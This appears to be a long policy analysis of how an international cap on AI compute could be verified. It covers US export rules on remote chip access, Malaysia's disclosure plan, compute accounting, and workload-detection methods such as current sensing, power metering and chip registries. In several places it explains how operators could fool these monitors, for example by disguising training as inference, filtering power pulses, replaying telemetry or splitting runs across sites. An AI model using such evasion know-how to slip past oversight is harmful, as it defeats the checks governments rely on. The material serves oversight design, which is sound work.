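In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not expressly cover renting (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), so Chinese companies that could not buy the chips seemed free to rent them abroad. Analysts soon began regularly listing Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of American AI chips.

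The interim final rule "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" took effect on 19 November 2026, while BIS was still inviting comments on it. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists faster development of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among BIS's stated fears.

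Suppliers need a licence if they knowingly equip a foreign data centre that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s). A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would exceed the threshold.

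The 12 million TPP threshold triggers a licence application and is not a yearly cap. BIS reviews applications case by case, and the rule sets no total for a customer, a country or a year. BIS could approve 100,000 H100s for one Chinese company in January and another 100,000 in February. If it refused every application, the threshold would in effect cap each site, but not a buyer's total purchases over the year.

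BIS counts separate data centres together if they share resources and workloads over a network as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster among several connected buildings. But if ten unconnected data centres each rented 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, none of them would exceed the threshold, although the company would have 7,000. A committee that added up rentals by customer would notice this.

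#### Checks on the customer's customers

The rule still applies to a supplier that doesn't ask who will use the chips. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including checks on whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

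Chip suppliers also have to check more than the customer who signs the contract. Holland & Knight explain that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. If a data centre in Thailand rents chips to a laboratory in Singapore that trains a model for a client in Shanghai, the chip supplier has to consider that client.

A data centre's customers may also change years after the chips arrive. Under the rule, the data centre needs permission before it starts serving restricted companies above the threshold, even if it did not import the chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers that ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty. A purchase cap would need a similar duty, because a report filed at the time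 of sale cannot show who will use the chips three years later.

#### Monthly reports on shipments to five countries

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the monthly reports are filed. The supplier, not the recipient, files them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

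If an American cloud company expands in Malaysia, for example, its server supplier needs no licence but has to report each transaction. For most other recipients, BIS has the supplier's licence application. From the two sets of records, BIS should be able to count most of the new advanced chips that legally reach these five countries. A country cap requires this count, but both sets of records come from suppliers, and BIS has no second report to check them against.

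The Commerce Department also says it will look for countries that tolerate evasion. According to The Vanguard USA, the department could respond by restricting imports or adding companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

#### The transition and the exemptions

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify what happens to an operator that applies but has no licence by then, or which factors BIS will weigh in its case-by-case reviews.

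Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the supplier sends BIS details of the arrangement. This exemption is uncertain, however. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points to a passage in the preamble that lets operators serving such systems continue for 90 days but then requires a licence.

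A larger gap is that the rule covers only foreign data centres, while most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. According to National Law Review, a Chinese company that rents chips in the United States falls outside the rule's text because the chips have never left the country. A cap's committee would need to count these rentals in the company's total, whereas BIS can more easily accept the gap because American authorities have other powers over data centres on their own territory.

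### Whether BIS may regulate a service

BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and confirmed this in 2014 (law firm Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). BIS reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer.

BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud services, but Congress did not pass it. WilmerHale read this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law. The firm considers it unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

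BIS answers that it is regulating hardware. It treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", which export law already covers. That argument is stronger for new shipments, where a supplier exports a chip, than for a data centre that has owned its chips for years and changes only its customers.

BIS also claims that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals. Under its reading, chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power, even if someone else owns the chips. This test depends on the customer's share rather than the number of chips, so it could apply to small data centres. BIS invites companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about earlier deals contestable, and many operators had relied on the published advice.

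A country that wanted to include rentals in a purchase cap could avoid this dispute by passing a law that names them.

### What cloud companies know about their customers

A cloud company knows who signs the contract, who pays and how many chips the customer uses, but it may not know who owns the customer or whether the customer is buying for someone else. "Know your customer" checks, which banks have long used to detect money laundering, are meant to find this out.

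In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration left office. The proposal would have covered data centres in the United States, which the November 2026 rule leaves out.

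Katten advises owners of foreign data centres to screen the people who ultimately own each customer and to ask what the customer will use the chips for, including training. It also recommends keeping a running total of each customer group's computing power across linked sites, and writing contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and allow the owner to audit or suspend a customer. A data centre owner that followed this advice would already have nearly all the information a rental report requires.

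Chipmakers can also influence these companies. Nvidia told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49% of new business, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). That is just below the share at which BIS would count a single Chinese company as a data centre's main user. But a percentage cap does not limit the total amount of Chinese business, which can grow as long as the partner's other business grows too.

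### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia plans to collect information from buyers. On 12 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that data centres would have to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, and 55 of them are in operation.

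American suppliers report or seek licences for what they send, and Malaysian data centres would declare what they receive. If the two governments compared their figures, they would have something close to two-sided reporting. Johari said US authorities could check with his government if they needed confirmation.

The plan is still at an early stage. The Digital Ministry expects to bring its data centre bill to Parliament in 2027, and the trade ministry does not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). The disclosure will cover only GPUs under US export controls. That suits a government trying to show Washington that it is enforcing American rules, but it would leave other chips out of a worldwide count of AI compute.

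Electricity figures could reveal a data centre that declares thousands of chips but uses hardly any power, though they cannot give an exact chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that the power a chip draws varies in practice and that Malaysia's plan lacks physical audits.

Suppose a site draws 10 megawatts and each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, needs between 1 and 1.5 kilowatts. The site could be running from about 6,700 to 10,000 chips. If its operator had imported 10,000 and sent 3,000 abroad, the electricity figures would still be consistent with its declaration. Serial numbers and an occasional inspection would show whether the chips were still there, but the minister did not say whether the law would require either.

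### Deals that the reports miss

Any reporting threshold gives buyers a reason to split their orders. If companies had to report only deals of 1,000 H100s or more, a buyer could place twelve orders of 900 and acquire 10,800 without a report. The overseer can prevent this by adding up a whole corporate group's orders over the year, as BIS would have done for small orders under the AI Diffusion Rule. It could also require chipmakers to report every sale, since there are few of them and they keep these records anyway. But much of their output goes first to server manufacturers, who sell to many more buyers, and those buyers could again split their orders to stay under the threshold.

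A buyer can also split purchases among companies that look independent. BIS asks about control as well as ownership, partly to catch businesses that a restricted company has spun off. If a front company has different owners and a private agreement to pass on its chips, the ownership records will show nothing unusual.

Resales are easy to miss because the second seller may be a small company that has never dealt with the committee. Johari described parties who rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. In this kind of rental, called colocation, the data centre supplies the building, power and cooling, while the tenant owns the chips. The data centre's owner may therefore report accurately on the building but give little information about who uses the computing power.

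The company that buys AI chips may not be the one that uses them. Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Tan (2026), *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Megaspeed says it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously". If the account is correct, a sales report naming only Speedmatrix would identify the buyer correctly but omit Alibaba, the company using the chips.

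A system that records only purchases misses long rental contracts. A customer that reports a rental contract at signing may later extend the term, add chips or transfer the capacity to another company, so the overseer would need a new report for each change. The overseer would also need an inventory of the contracts already running when the cap began. Otherwise, customers could sign long contracts in the months before and keep that capacity from being counted.

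Some companies design their own chips, which don't appear in Nvidia's or AMD's sales. Google's TPUs are the largest example. Google still makes a purchase that can be reported, because it pays Broadcom to supply the chips, which TSMC manufactures. The cap's rules would have to count a delivery from a manufacturer to a chip's designer as a purchase. A November 2026 BIS rule already requires manufacturers to obtain a licence before transferring certain advanced chips for designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised.

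Comparing suppliers' reports with customers' reports doesn't work if a company or state makes the chips it uses, because the committee would receive only one report. A cap that included China would face this problem if Chinese manufacturers supplied the state directly. The committee would then depend on the government's own figures unless it could inspect the factories.

### Cost and confidentiality

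The November 2026 rule is 132 pages long, and Holland & Knight expect it to place a significant new burden on companies throughout the chip supply chain. Much of that burden comes from having to investigate their customers' customers. A basic transaction report would be much less work, because the chip model, quantity, date and parties are already on the invoice.

Reporting would also add little to the price of a large order. At $30,000 a chip, 1,000 H100s cost $30 million, so even a report that cost $100,000 to prepare and check would add only 0.3%. The same expense would be a serious burden on a university buying 20 chips for $600,000, so a threshold for buyers is worth keeping even though it encourages them to split purchases to stay below it. Delay may cost a large buyer more than the paperwork, since expensive buildings stand idle while the company waits for approval. The overseer could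 limit the delay by giving itself a short deadline, after which a sale within the buyer's allowance could go ahead.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection. A developer's chip orders reveal how fast it is expanding, and its rental contracts may reveal when it plans a large training run. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that most Malaysian operators had confidentiality agreements with their clients. He proposed a secure reporting channel that would let authorities identify affected sites without exposing commercially sensitive information. A law could also override the agreements, although operators might still fear leaks.

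An international committee would find it harder to gain this trust, because its members would include the home governments of rival companies. The oil committee published North Korea's imports by month and by supplying country without naming every buyer. A compute committee could likewise leave the individual reports with a small secretariat and publish only national totals. But in a country with one large AI company, the national total would nearly reveal that company's purchases. Yearly totals would reveal less about the timing of its orders than monthly ones, but would give other governments less time to object before the country exceeded its cap.

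## Measuring the computing power used in training

A committee can learn from transaction reports how many chips a company has, but not whether the company uses them to train very large models or to answer customers' questions. The committee can administer a purchase cap without that information, but needs it if the cap comes with a limit on training runs, or if governments want to know whether the cap is preventing the runs they fear.

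A developer can estimate the computation in a training run from the size of the model and its training data, or from the time its chips spent on the run. The two estimates usually agree to within a factor of two, which is accurate enough to tell a large model from a small one but not to rule out a hidden run in a large data centre.

### Two estimates of the same run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, the chips make a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each of the model's parameters. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass takes about four. The total for a run is therefore:

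training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This formula is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so only those count. The formula also omits the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which matters more when the training texts are very long.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model it released in 2024, to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

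6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Erben and colleagues compare this with a more detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts. It gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only about 6% more.

The hardware method uses the earlier formula, chips × peak speed × utilisation × time. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million H100-hours, or 78 days on the 16,384 chips Meta used. At their peak speed for 16-bit numbers, those chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%, or 37% with the more detailed count. Both figures are plausible, since utilisation in language model training is typically between 20% and 60%.

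An inspector who knew the chip-hours but not the utilisation would be much less certain of the computing power used. At 20% utilisation, the Llama run comes to 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 60% it comes to 6.6 × 10²⁵. The common assumption of 40% can be well off. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports training a small model on 128 H100s at a measured 558 trillion operations per second per chip, or 56% of peak. Assuming 40% would have understated the computing power used in that run by almost 30%.

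Erben and colleagues found 23 models with enough published data to apply both methods, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They would require developers to report both estimates and would compare the geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the legal threshold. The hardware figures are usually less sensitive, because they reveal neither the model's design nor the amount of training data. These figures also cover every training technique, as long as the work runs on chips the developer controls, but they don't show what share of the computation each technique used.

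Comparing the two estimates is a weak test for false reports. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could halve one of its figures and stay well inside that limit, or falsify both consistently and leave no gap.

### What counts as training

People must agree on which computation counts towards a training total before anyone can check it. The EU needed rules for this because the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to a model's "cumulative" computation. The European Commission (2025) set out its rules in its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says it will base its enforcement on them.

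Developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines apply this rule to the main doubtful cases as follows.

| Type of computation | Commission's rule |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters, including fine-tuning | Count |
| Operations on low-precision numbers | Count the same as any other operation |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Count |
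| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Leave out |
| Training the separate models whose parameters go into a merged model | Count |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | Leave out |
| Training a reward model | Leave out |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Leave out |
| Testing the model | Leave out |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | Leave out |

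#### Recomputation

The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often have the chips discard some of them and recalculate them later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

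The Commission leaves out the difference because recomputation does not make the model more capable. But a committee that compares the declaration with the chips' output would find 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, which is five times the largest training run allowed under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues. Recomputation may not explain all of it. Repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations to the usual six, an increase of one third, so a developer whose chips performed 50% more operations than it declared would have to account for the rest.

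#### Number precision

The Commission counts every operation equally, so a developer can't shrink its total by switching to lower precision. Erben and colleagues offer some support for this rule, reporting that a model trained with 32-bit operations performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations.

Precision still complicates the hardware method, because the peak speed must match the number format the chips used. If one chip trains a model with 16-bit numbers while serving another with 8-bit numbers, its utilisation figure does not separate the two jobs. Erben and colleagues would then use the 8-bit peak speed, which may overstate the total.

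#### Failed and experimental runs

The Commission excludes experiments that precede a large run if they improve the final model only through what researchers learned from them. Otherwise, a developer would have to assign years of general research to a particular model.

Excluding failed experiments from the measurement would be risky under a ceiling on training runs, because a developer could describe an illegal run as a failed experiment and keep the model. The number of operations does not show whether the developer discarded the result, so the committee would have to check large experiments as carefully as successful runs.

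#### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Producing the answers can take far more computation than learning from them. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to choose each move during practice games and 10¹¹ FLOP to learn from it. Leaving out the practice games would make its total training computation appear about 540 times smaller.

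Erben and colleagues would include the computation for the practice games, because the moves depended on the program's state at the time and would have been of little use for training another program. The Commission's annex has no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but its rule on private synthetic data appears to cover answers that a developer generates for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100.

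Public synthetic data is exempt because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer close to the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing the data it generated. Erben and colleagues would also exclude any synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

#### Distillation

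A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Under the Commission's rules, the larger model's training does not count toward the smaller model's total. If a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train the larger model, then 5 × 10²⁴ to generate its answers and train the smaller model on them, the smaller model stays below the EU threshold, although it may have acquired much of the larger model's ability.

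The reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning are also excluded. Both exclusions spare developers from tracing a chain of earlier models, some of which may belong to other companies.

#### The error margin

Developers may use either estimation method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A reported 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could represent actual compute of anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that spans the EU threshold. An error of this size would cause more disputes under a cap that made larger runs illegal.

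The Commission's exclusions suit a regulator assessing one model, but a committee that wants to know how much computing a data centre did in a year needs a second total covering everything the chips computed, including recomputation, experiments and parent models.

### Compute accounting

Compute accounting treats a data centre's computing power like money in a company's books. The operator declares what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the committee subtracts the verified work from what the chips could have done:

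unexplained compute = capacity − verified use

The operator passes if the unexplained compute is too small for a prohibited run, so the inspectors do not have to prove how every remaining hour was used.

If a data centre runs 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation in a country that bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, its accounts for one year might look like this.

| Entry | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 12.5 × 10²⁶ |
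| Verified training runs, each below the ceiling | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| Verified service to users | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Verified experiments and other work | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Unexplained | 0.5 × 10²⁶ |

Underestimating the chips' capacity by about 10% could hide a prohibited run. The operator seems to pass because the unexplained compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what such a run would take. But if the chips averaged 44% utilisation instead of 40%, they could have performed another 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The unexplained compute would then be 1.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 1.75 times what a prohibited run would take.

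The error grows with the size of the data centre, while the ceiling stays the same. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, a 10% error is as large as a whole prohibited run once a data centre has about 80,000 H100s. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, this happens at only about 800 H100s.

The committee could avoid underestimating capacity by assuming the highest utilisation that the chips can achieve. *Deep Ignorance* cites an estimate of 794.5 trillion operations per second, about 80% of peak, for an H100 doing the matrix multiplications that dominate AI work. But the capacity in the example would then be 25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and more than half would be unexplained even if the operator had declared everything honestly.

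#### Counting hours instead of operations

Scher and Thiergart note that the books can also be kept in chip-hours, which removes the uncertainty about total capacity. The 100,000 chips in the example provide 876 million chip-hours a year, whatever their utilisation. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run that reaches the ceiling takes about 47 million chip-hours at 60% utilisation, so the operator passes if inspectors can verify about 95% of the hours. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, they would have to verify 99.95%.

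Counting hours works only if the declared work filled the verified hours. An operator could declare that a chip spent an hour answering questions when it spent half of that hour on a hidden training run. The operator could also report another job's operations as recomputation. The uncertainty would then be in the verified entries rather than in the capacity.

An operator could also spread a prohibited run across several data centres. If ten sites each had 0.2 × 10²⁶ unexplained FLOP, each would pass on its own, but together they would have enough for two runs at the ceiling. The committee would therefore have to combine the accounts of all sites that could work together. Scher and Thiergart expect that better methods of training across many sites may force inspectors to monitor data centres with only hundreds or a few thousand chips.

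### Checking the declared work

The reliability of the accounts depends on how well inspectors check each entry. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the main methods by feasibility and development time.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed records of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on communication between groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
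| Comparing power use and network activity with an approved baseline | High | Under 2 years |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Rerunning samples of a workload | Medium | 1–5 years |
| AI chips that can only run finished models | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Secure monitoring processors attached to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

These are rough judgements about a rivalry between governments with large resources and strong reasons to cheat. The same methods might be easier to apply to companies under national law. Researchers have since tested electric current measurements on real chips, but the larger systems are still mostly designs.

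#### Records from cloud companies

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies convert their usage records into FLOP with the hardware formula and report each customer's total to BIS, or to accredited auditors, twice a year. Auditors would compare the totals with billing records and with logs of which chips each customer received.

A customer could still divide its work among several cloud providers, so the proposal includes a platform where providers could share information. If Company A used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each of three providers, each provider would see less than 10²⁶, but the platform would show the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

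Billing records give only an upper limit on the size of a training run, because they do not show how much of the billed time went to other work. Erben and colleagues suggest also looking at the type of cluster. A customer that rents tens of thousands of chips on one fast network for weeks is probably training a large model. Billing records are less useful when the cloud company and the developer are the same firm, as at Google, because nobody outside the firm has separate records.

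#### Rerunning samples

The developer keeps a detailed log of the data and settings and regularly saves copies of the model so that an inspector can check the training run. The inspector picks a short stretch of the run, repeats the training from the copy saved at its start, and compares the result with the next saved copy. If they match, the declared work probably took place.

The inspector does not have to repeat the whole run. Suppose the developer invented 5% of the log to cover time that the chips spent on something else, and that rerunning an invented stretch always exposes it. With 60 randomly chosen stretches, the chance of finding at least one fake is:

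1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

If the developer invented only 1% of the log, the inspector would need to repeat about 300 stretches for the same chance. The computing time this takes depends on how long each stretch is. If the log divides a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B into 10,000 stretches, repeating 60 of them would take 1,000 H100s about a week.

The main obstacle is secrecy, because the inspector needs the developer's code, data and model, which Scher and Thiergart expect could be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. They propose doing the reruns in a data centre that both sides trust, which would report only whether the samples matched, but no such data centre exists yet. Reruns also confirm only that the declared work happened, not that the chips did nothing else at the same time.

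#### Measuring a chip's electric current

The current a chip draws changes with the work it does, so a sensor outside the chip may be able to distinguish training from inference without seeing any code. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review from April, argued that power use alone could not separate AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no one had systematically tested whether workloads could be classified when operators try to disguise them. Two experiments later in the year addressed both objections, at least at small scale.

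*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured the current drawn by a single H200, a newer relative of the H100. A Rogowski probe, a coil that fits around a power cable, took 10 million readings a second. The resulting 930 five-second traces covered 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. The paper's classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. The chip's updates to the model's parameters seemed to make training especially easy to recognise.

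Another 680 traces came from training disguised as inference in four ways. The detector was tested on each disguise after being prepared using only the other three. It caught at least 99% of the hidden training for three disguises but did worse on the remaining one, and an operator needs only one disguise that works.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current supplied to GPUs during permitted work and had a detector flag anything that differed from it, rather than teaching the detector what training looks like. In 23.4 hours of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows containing prohibited training, including training hidden by five methods of evasion. Alternating training with declared inference would undermine accounts kept in chip-hours, but the detector caught all 188 episodes of this, usually within about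 three seconds.

The detector depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the detector raised the alarm almost constantly during declared idle periods, so the mistake was obvious. But if the operator trained a model while inspectors were making the recording, the detector could later treat training as normal and raise no alarm. As a safeguard, Scher and Thiergart had proposed two years earlier that inspectors read the code while they make the recording and afterwards watch only the measurements. Inspectors would have to repeat this whenever the operator substantially changed its software.

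False alarms are another difficulty. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If each of 100,000 chips had its own detector that raised false alarms at the same rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when detectors on thousands of chips raised alarms together for days, since a very large run needs many chips for a long time. Neither experiment tested this on a large cluster.

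Installing a sensor on every chip would be a large job and require access to the building. Collecting the chips' own readings of power and activity would be cheaper. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) assembled these readings from 93 training workloads, including 59 that the experimenters had disguised. It also cites a more detailed method that identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy but added 1,200% to 5,300% overhead in running time or other resources. However, an operator that controls the machine can falsify the chip's readings or replay old ones.

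#### Measuring the power of a whole data centre

A meter on the data centre's power supply would make thousands of sensors unnecessary. During a large training run, the chips carry out each step together, so their power use rises and falls together. The power use of chips answering users' questions doesn't follow this pattern, because the questions arrive at different times.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a data centre's power draw as a fixed overhead plus the power used for AI work. In its illustrations, the power draw pulses 0.9 times a second during training and 0.5 times a second during fine-tuning. An inspector would look for these pulses in the combined power draw of all the chips.

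The operator can hide the pulse by filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around it, which leaves the rest of the signal unchanged. Finding equipment on site that smooths the power supply would prove little, because it also has a legitimate use in preventing sudden swings that can disturb the grid. For now, a sensor near the chip has much better experimental support than a meter at the edge of the site.

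#### Watching and limiting network traffic

A data centre receives data and code from outside and sends results back. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a time for all traffic that crosses the site's external connection. A hash is a short code calculated from data that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The committee could later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the recorded traffic. The method provides evidence of what the cluster did, but someone would still have to check whether that work was allowed.

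Limits on network speed could prevent large training runs rather than detect them. Scher and Thiergart describe dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Training across several groups usually requires each group to share its adjustments to all the model's parameters. For a model with 405 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers, one exchange would involve 810 gigabytes and take 18 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A training run needs many such exchanges. Answering questions in text requires very little data, so the same connection would be more than enough for that.

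Inspectors could check the network equipment in person and watch it with cameras, without seeing any code. But limiting data exchange between groups of chips would also hamper legitimate services that handle images or video, and new training methods may need to exchange much less data. The limit also would not prevent training within a group. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months, so limiting traffic between groups of that size would not enforce the ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues.

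#### Monitoring inside the hardware

A secure processor beside each AI chip could record what the chip does, count its operations or compare the contents of its memory with the operator's declaration. The processor and the chip would sit in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with the enclosure. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready for existing chips less than two years after development starts. Both sides would have to trust the processor, which is difficult if one of them designed it.

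Such a processor could narrow the recomputation gap by counting the operations the chip performed instead of relying on the developer's formula. It would still need a rule for deciding which operations are suspicious, since training and inference use the same basic arithmetic.

#### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes that rule harder to write. While a model generates answers for its own training, the chips are doing inference, and only a later step updates the model. For AlphaGo Zero, 99.8% of the computation for each move went into choosing it. According to an estimate cited by Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20% of R1's training compute after the initial training on text, much of it to improve the model's reasoning.

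A developer could place the generating chips in one building and the updating chips in another. Current sensors in the first building would correctly report inference. Limits on network speed would not interfere much with this arrangement, because the answers are text. The committee would have to trace the answers by matching outgoing traffic to declared customers or by examining the training data used in the second building.

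## Tracking chips and finding undeclared ones

A committee can check what a data centre's chips are doing only if it knows the chips are there. It can track new chips from the factory, because a few companies make nearly all of them, but tracking gets harder after the first sale. Researchers have traced about 78% of the world's most advanced AI chips to an owning company and know the location of far fewer. Chips that are already missing from the records are hard to find, because a building with 1,000 of them looks much like any other commercial building.

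### From the factory to the data centre

TSMC prints many copies of an AI chip's design on a silicon wafer. A packaging plant mounts each working copy beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip busy. Server makers then install the packaged chips, often eight to a server, and sell the servers to data centre operators, directly or through distributors. An overseer could collect different records at each step.

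| Step | Who carries it out | What an overseer could record |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | Customer, design, number of wafers and of working chips |
| Memory supply | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks delivered to each packaging plant |
| Packaging and testing | Mainly TSMC | Finished chips, rejects and a serial number for each chip |
| Server assembly | Many manufacturers | Which chips went into which server |
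| Sale and shipping | Chip designers, server makers and distributors | Buyer, ultimate owner and destination |
| Installation | Data centre operators | Building, date and the serial numbers that arrived |

The first three steps are the easiest to watch because so few companies are involved. Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other company can yet match TSMC's advanced packaging in scale or in the share of chips that work. A government making AI chips in secret would need its own plant and the advanced lithography machines that only ASML makes. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret plant for frontier AI chips infeasible today. If tracking failed completely, governments could still halt production at the few existing plants.

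Records from different companies can also be checked against each other. Suppose each chip needs six stacks of memory, and the memory makers deliver 6.3 million stacks to a packaging plant that reports 1 million finished chips. The reported chips account for 6 million stacks, so the other 300,000 are in the plant's warehouse, were defective or went into 50,000 unreported chips. An inspector can find out which by counting the stock and the rejects.

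A chipmaker can count its chips accurately and still not know who will receive them if the buyer orders through a front company. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC.

After packaging, the number of companies handling the chips grows quickly, although the chip's designer keeps some influence over them. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners in late 2026 to stop sending AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET. But Nvidia has no such influence over a customer that already has its servers and resells them.

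### A registry of chips

A chip registry would join these records into one history for each chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that an entry might contain a serial number, the company that bought the chip and the place or country where it operates. To support a purchase cap, the entry would also need the chip's computing power and every later owner. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) combine a global registry with chain-of-custody records, in which each holder of a chip signs for it, in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They warn that tracking would not be enough without legal limits and technical restrictions on what the chips can do.

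New chips can enter the registry at the packaging plant, before anyone has a reason to hide them. For the millions of chips already in use, the overseer would have to rely on owners' declarations and then send inspectors to check them. If an owner left chips out of a declaration, no later transaction would reveal the omission as long as the chips stayed where they were.

Scher and Thiergart would track both chips and data centres, but they expect chip records to be more reliable. This is partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, which makes the size of any single building less informative. They add that secret data centres may be hard to detect, whereas all chips pass through a narrow supply chain.

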